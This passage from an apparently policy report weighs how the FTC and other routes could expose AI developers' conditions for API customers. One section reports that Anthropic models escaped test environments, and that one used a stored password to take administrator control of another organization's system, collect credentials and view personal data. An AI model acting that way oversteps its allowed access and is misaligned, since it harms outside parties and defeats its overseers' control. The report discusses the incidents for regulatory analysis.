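The FTC also planned to question METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) calls METR a "prominent safety watchdog." Its records could help the FTC check a developer's account of how a model behaved in testing. They would probably reveal little about API customers, because METR doesn't oversee the businesses that build on the models it tests.

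Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to reporters' questions about the investigation, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Anthropic later told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm the warning. The evidence is weak, since the FTC had also demanded testimony from people at other companies, and a company selling shares has a legal incentive to list every risk it can think of.

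By early December, the FTC had not announced a lawsuit or a settlement.

### A CID compared with a 6(b) order

When the FTC's consumer protection staff investigate unfair or deceptive practices, they have to use CIDs instead of ordinary subpoenas.

| | CID | Section 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To investigate possible violations of the law | To learn about a company, a practice or an industry |
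| Suspected violation | The FTC must describe the conduct and the law it may violate, but doesn't need proof | Not necessary |
| Documents | Yes, and physical objects too | Yes, in practice |
| Testimony | Yes | No, only written answers, which the FTC can require under oath |
| Number of recipients | No fixed limit in an investigation of specific companies | Usually nine or fewer, unless the White House approves more |
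| If a company refuses | A court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt | The same, plus a daily penalty after a notice of default |
| Confidentiality | The investigation is normally private, and public-records requests can't reach the answers | The FTC usually announces the study but must protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Public report | Not normally | Usually |
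| Likely result | A lawsuit, a settlement or no action | A staff report, perhaps with recommendations |

Testimony is the biggest advantage of a CID. Suppose a developer writes that it "regularly reviews" high-risk customers. In a 6(b) study, FTC staff would have to send another question and wait, whereas in an investigation they can ask an executive under oath how many customers the company reviewed last month, who reviewed them and what they found.

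The FTC can also serve a CID on a company outside the United States. This could help with foreign developers, although a company with no American business might still ignore the demand.

The number of recipients may be a problem for the investigation, which the senior official who spoke to Reuters described as industry-wide. If the FTC sent the same questions to ten or more companies, one of them might argue that the agency needed White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, as it does for a large 6(b) study.

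Outsiders don't know exactly what the FTC asked in October. If a company petitioned the Commission to limit or cancel its demand, they could find out, because the FTC normally publishes those petitions, often with the demand attached. When it starts a 6(b) study, the FTC usually publishes a sample order.

### Escaped agents and ordinary customers

The incidents that prompted the demands mostly happened during the developers' own testing. According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills with an outside partner, and an error left the environment connected to the internet.

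In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests.

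The FTC can now ask who was monitoring those sessions, why nobody stopped them sooner and what Anthropic had told the public about its testing. It may have many more incidents to ask about. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) cited earlier Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents.

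But even a complete account of an escape would not show whether Anthropic had ever audited a tutoring app that uses Claude. The FTC would have to ask about that separately. It might have asked about it under the heading of safeguards, since its 2023 CID to OpenAI included questions about API customers. More than three years later, the FTC hasn't published OpenAI's answers.

An investigation can become public through a lawsuit or a settlement. The government's 2019 complaint against Facebook described in detail how the company had let outside apps collect users' data. But a complaint usually contains only the facts the government needs to prove its case. If the FTC sued a developer over false advertising, it would have no reason to describe the developer's lawful practices or compare them with Google's, even though that comparison would help a business choose a supplier.

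A settlement could also do more for users than a report. The FTC could use one to require OpenAI to audit its API customers every year and send the agency the results. That would change what OpenAI does, but no one would learn from it whether xAI does the same.

Ferguson's comments leave it unclear whether the FTC will pursue customer terms. He has suggested that developers should be liable when they direct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks, Reuters reported. According to Walker, he has also accused AI companies of frightening Americans to win a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. He therefore seems unlikely to push developers to set stricter terms for start-ups, but he might want to know whether developers already use safety requirements to hold back competitors.

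### Is a 6(b) study now redundant?

FTC staff could learn a lot about API customers by adding questions to the current investigation. The agency might then learn little more about OpenAI and Anthropic from a study.

A 6(b) study would still give the public a report, and it would cover companies the FTC may not be investigating, including the cloud companies that resell access to models. The FTC has run a study and an investigation at the same time before, with the pharmacy benefit managers.

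The investigation would probably make OpenAI and Anthropic more guarded in answering a study. Their lawyers would check every answer against what the companies had already told investigators. If the FTC asked why a company had stopped approving customers in advance, it might get only a short answer, carefully worded by lawyers.

Caution would do less damage to answers about records and numbers. Whether a developer suspended a customer in March is a matter of fact, and willfully lying about it in a 6(b) report is a crime. The investigation might make some answers more reliable, because the company will already have searched its files and will not want to contradict itself. The FTC could therefore get useful results during the investigation if it asked mostly for contracts, counts and logs rather than explanations.

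Waiting for the investigation to end might produce franker answers, but it could take years, and nobody outside the FTC would know how long.

### What other routes offer

The table shows what each alternative could reveal about the conditions developers set for API customers, as of early December 2026.

| Route | What it reveals about API conditions | Who learns it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
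| California's SB 53 | General restrictions on using each new frontier model | The public | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | No, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The usage policy and technical information that deployers need | Deployers, and the European Commission if it asks | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
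| Securities filings | Risks that matter to investors | The public | Yes, for companies selling shares to the public |
| Lawsuits | Evidence relevant to the particular claims | The parties, and sometimes the public | Yes, with several pending against OpenAI |
| Federal testing framework | Very little | The federal government | Yes, but voluntary |
| Federal incident mandate | Perhaps some incidents at deployers | The federal government | Announced in October 2026, with an uncertain legal basis |
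| Congressional subpoena | Whatever a committee asks for | The committee, which can publish it | Yes, if a committee chooses to use it |
| Law ordering a study | Whatever Congress specifies | Congress and probably the public | No |

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring the disclosure that the Center for American Progress wanted. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on using it.

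But developers only have to publish rules that are "generally applicable". If OpenAI let one large customer turn off OpenAI's monitoring, it would not have to publish that exception. Developers also don't have to report how many API customers they checked or suspended.

The rest of SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can report incidents too, but a talking toy bear giving a child dangerous advice probably wouldn't count.

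Even the escapes that Anthropic described to investors might not have counted as critical safety incidents. The law's definition, as enacted, mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were evading oversight.

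California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries of incident reports in 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a materially false statement about how the company is following its own safety plan.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the California law. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act should give researchers a second source of information about serious incidents, but it won't reveal much more about ordinary API customers.

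#### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to give documentation to businesses that want to build its model into their own products. The Act calls these businesses "downstream providers" and uses "deployer" for whoever uses the finished product. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits in enough detail for the business to meet its own legal obligations. It must also include the developer's acceptable use policy and technical instructions for integrating the model.

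A European toy company therefore has a legal right to information that would help it build a safer toy, and it can complain to EU regulators if the developer doesn't supply that information. But the company has no right to see what the developer requires of other toy companies, and the developer doesn't have to publish the documentation.

The European Commission can find out much more. It can demand documents and other information from developers to check whether they are following the AI Act. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could ask how a developer supports and supervises its API customers, but it would have to connect the questions to a duty in the Act, which the FTC doesn't have to do in a 6(b) study. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so Americans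 might learn little from its inquiries.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, addresses one of the Center's complaints. Developers of the riskiest models agree to tell deployers and users how to report serious incidents to them. This would help if My AI contributed to a death, but a user who got an offensive answer would still have to complain to Snap.

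#### Investors and courts

Anthropic's filing shows that securities law can lead companies to disclose things that safety laws don't. The public learned about the four escaped models because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. The company also warned that it could face claims over how customers use its technology, according to Almazora.

But investors mostly want to know what could cost them money. A company might have to disclose that a lawsuit over a deployer's chatbot could cost it $1 billion, but not that it had checked only 12 of the thousands of small businesses on its API. Companies that don't sell shares to the public can avoid these disclosures altogether.

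Plaintiffs can get more specific evidence. On September 28, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI, arguing that the company's safeguards were too weak. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, Walker reported. In October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi.

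If these cases go forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees. Judges often let companies keep such material confidential before trial, though some of it may become public as evidence. The claims are about OpenAI's own conduct and chatbot, so its contracts with deployers may not be relevant. A lawsuit over a deployer's product would be more useful. If a family sued both a toy company and the developer whose model the toy used, each company would have a reason to show what the other had failed to do.

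#### The White House

The Trump administration has asked developers for more cooperation in 2026, but mostly about their models rather than their customers. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Government testers could learn whether a model is good at hacking, but not what its developer will require of a start-up that buys access a month later. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

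On September 29, the leaders of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary safety accord at the White House. Constantin reported that they included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. Walker found the accord's rules similar to what the companies were already doing. It may therefore have changed little, but the FTC could treat a broken public promise as evidence of deception.

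In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced a mandate for the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. An announcement alone can't create a legal duty, so a company could reasonably ask which law requires it to comply.

Even if every company complied, the mandate's value for studying API customers would depend on what counts as an incident. If the mandate covered a deployer's chatbot that encouraged self-harm, the government might learn about cases that the developer would otherwise handle privately. A mandate limited to escaped agents and hacked systems would duplicate the FTC's investigation.

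#### Congress

In August, House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for answers about their rogue agents, as Constantin noted. Because they were in the minority, they couldn't issue subpoenas, so the companies could choose how much to tell them. Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027, when they take control of both houses.

A congressional committee needs a legitimate legislative purpose for a subpoena, and writing a law on AI safety easily qualifies. The committee could give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a few weeks to hand over their 50 largest API contracts and their suspension records. It could also publish contracts that the FTC's confidentiality rules would require the FTC to keep secret, because those rules don't apply to Congress. Developers would probably negotiate hard over publication, and a careful committee would leave out details that might help criminals.

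The Senate's investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising site used by sex traffickers, is an encouraging precedent. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage's records on how it screened ads. The chief executive refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to go to court. In January 2017, about 15 months after the subpoena, the subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that an ad involved a child and then published the ad anyway. Like an AI developer, Backpage had rules for its customers, and outsiders couldn't see how it enforced them until it was forced to produce its records.

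The Senate had a special law that let it sue to enforce the subpoena. The House has no such law, though it has gone to court without one. Either house can ask the Justice Department to prosecute someone who defies a subpoena, but the President's appointees would decide whether to bring the case. Committees also have far fewer economists and investigators than the FTC, and members may prefer holding a dramatic hearing with a chief executive to spending months comparing suspension rates.

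A congressional committee might get some of the information sooner by asking the FTC for it. Under the FTC Act, the agency can't use its confidentiality rules to withhold a company's answers from Congress, though it must tell the company about the request. The committee could ask for what OpenAI and Anthropic produced in response to the October demands, but this would include API contracts only if the FTC had asked for them. The FTC might also resist sharing evidence from an open investigation.

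Congress could also pass a law ordering a study, as it did in 2003 when it told the FTC to find out how accurate credit reports were. The FTC had 1,001 consumers review their reports with expert help. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after the consumer disputed it. Counting complaints couldn't have produced that figure, because many people never check their reports. A study of AI developers would need to check a random sample of customers for the same reason.

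Congress could also pass a law to resolve some of the difficulties with a 6(b) study. The law could expressly authorize a sample audit, exempt the study from the Paperwork Reduction Act and set a deadline. It could also bar the FTC from using the answers in enforcement, which might make developers more candid but would protect a company that admitted to breaking the law.

The deadline would be important, because the FTC published the credit report results in February 2013, more than nine years after Congress asked for them. A study of AI developers could move much faster, since the developers already have most of the records on their computers. But Congress would first have to pass a bill and either get the President's signature or override his veto.
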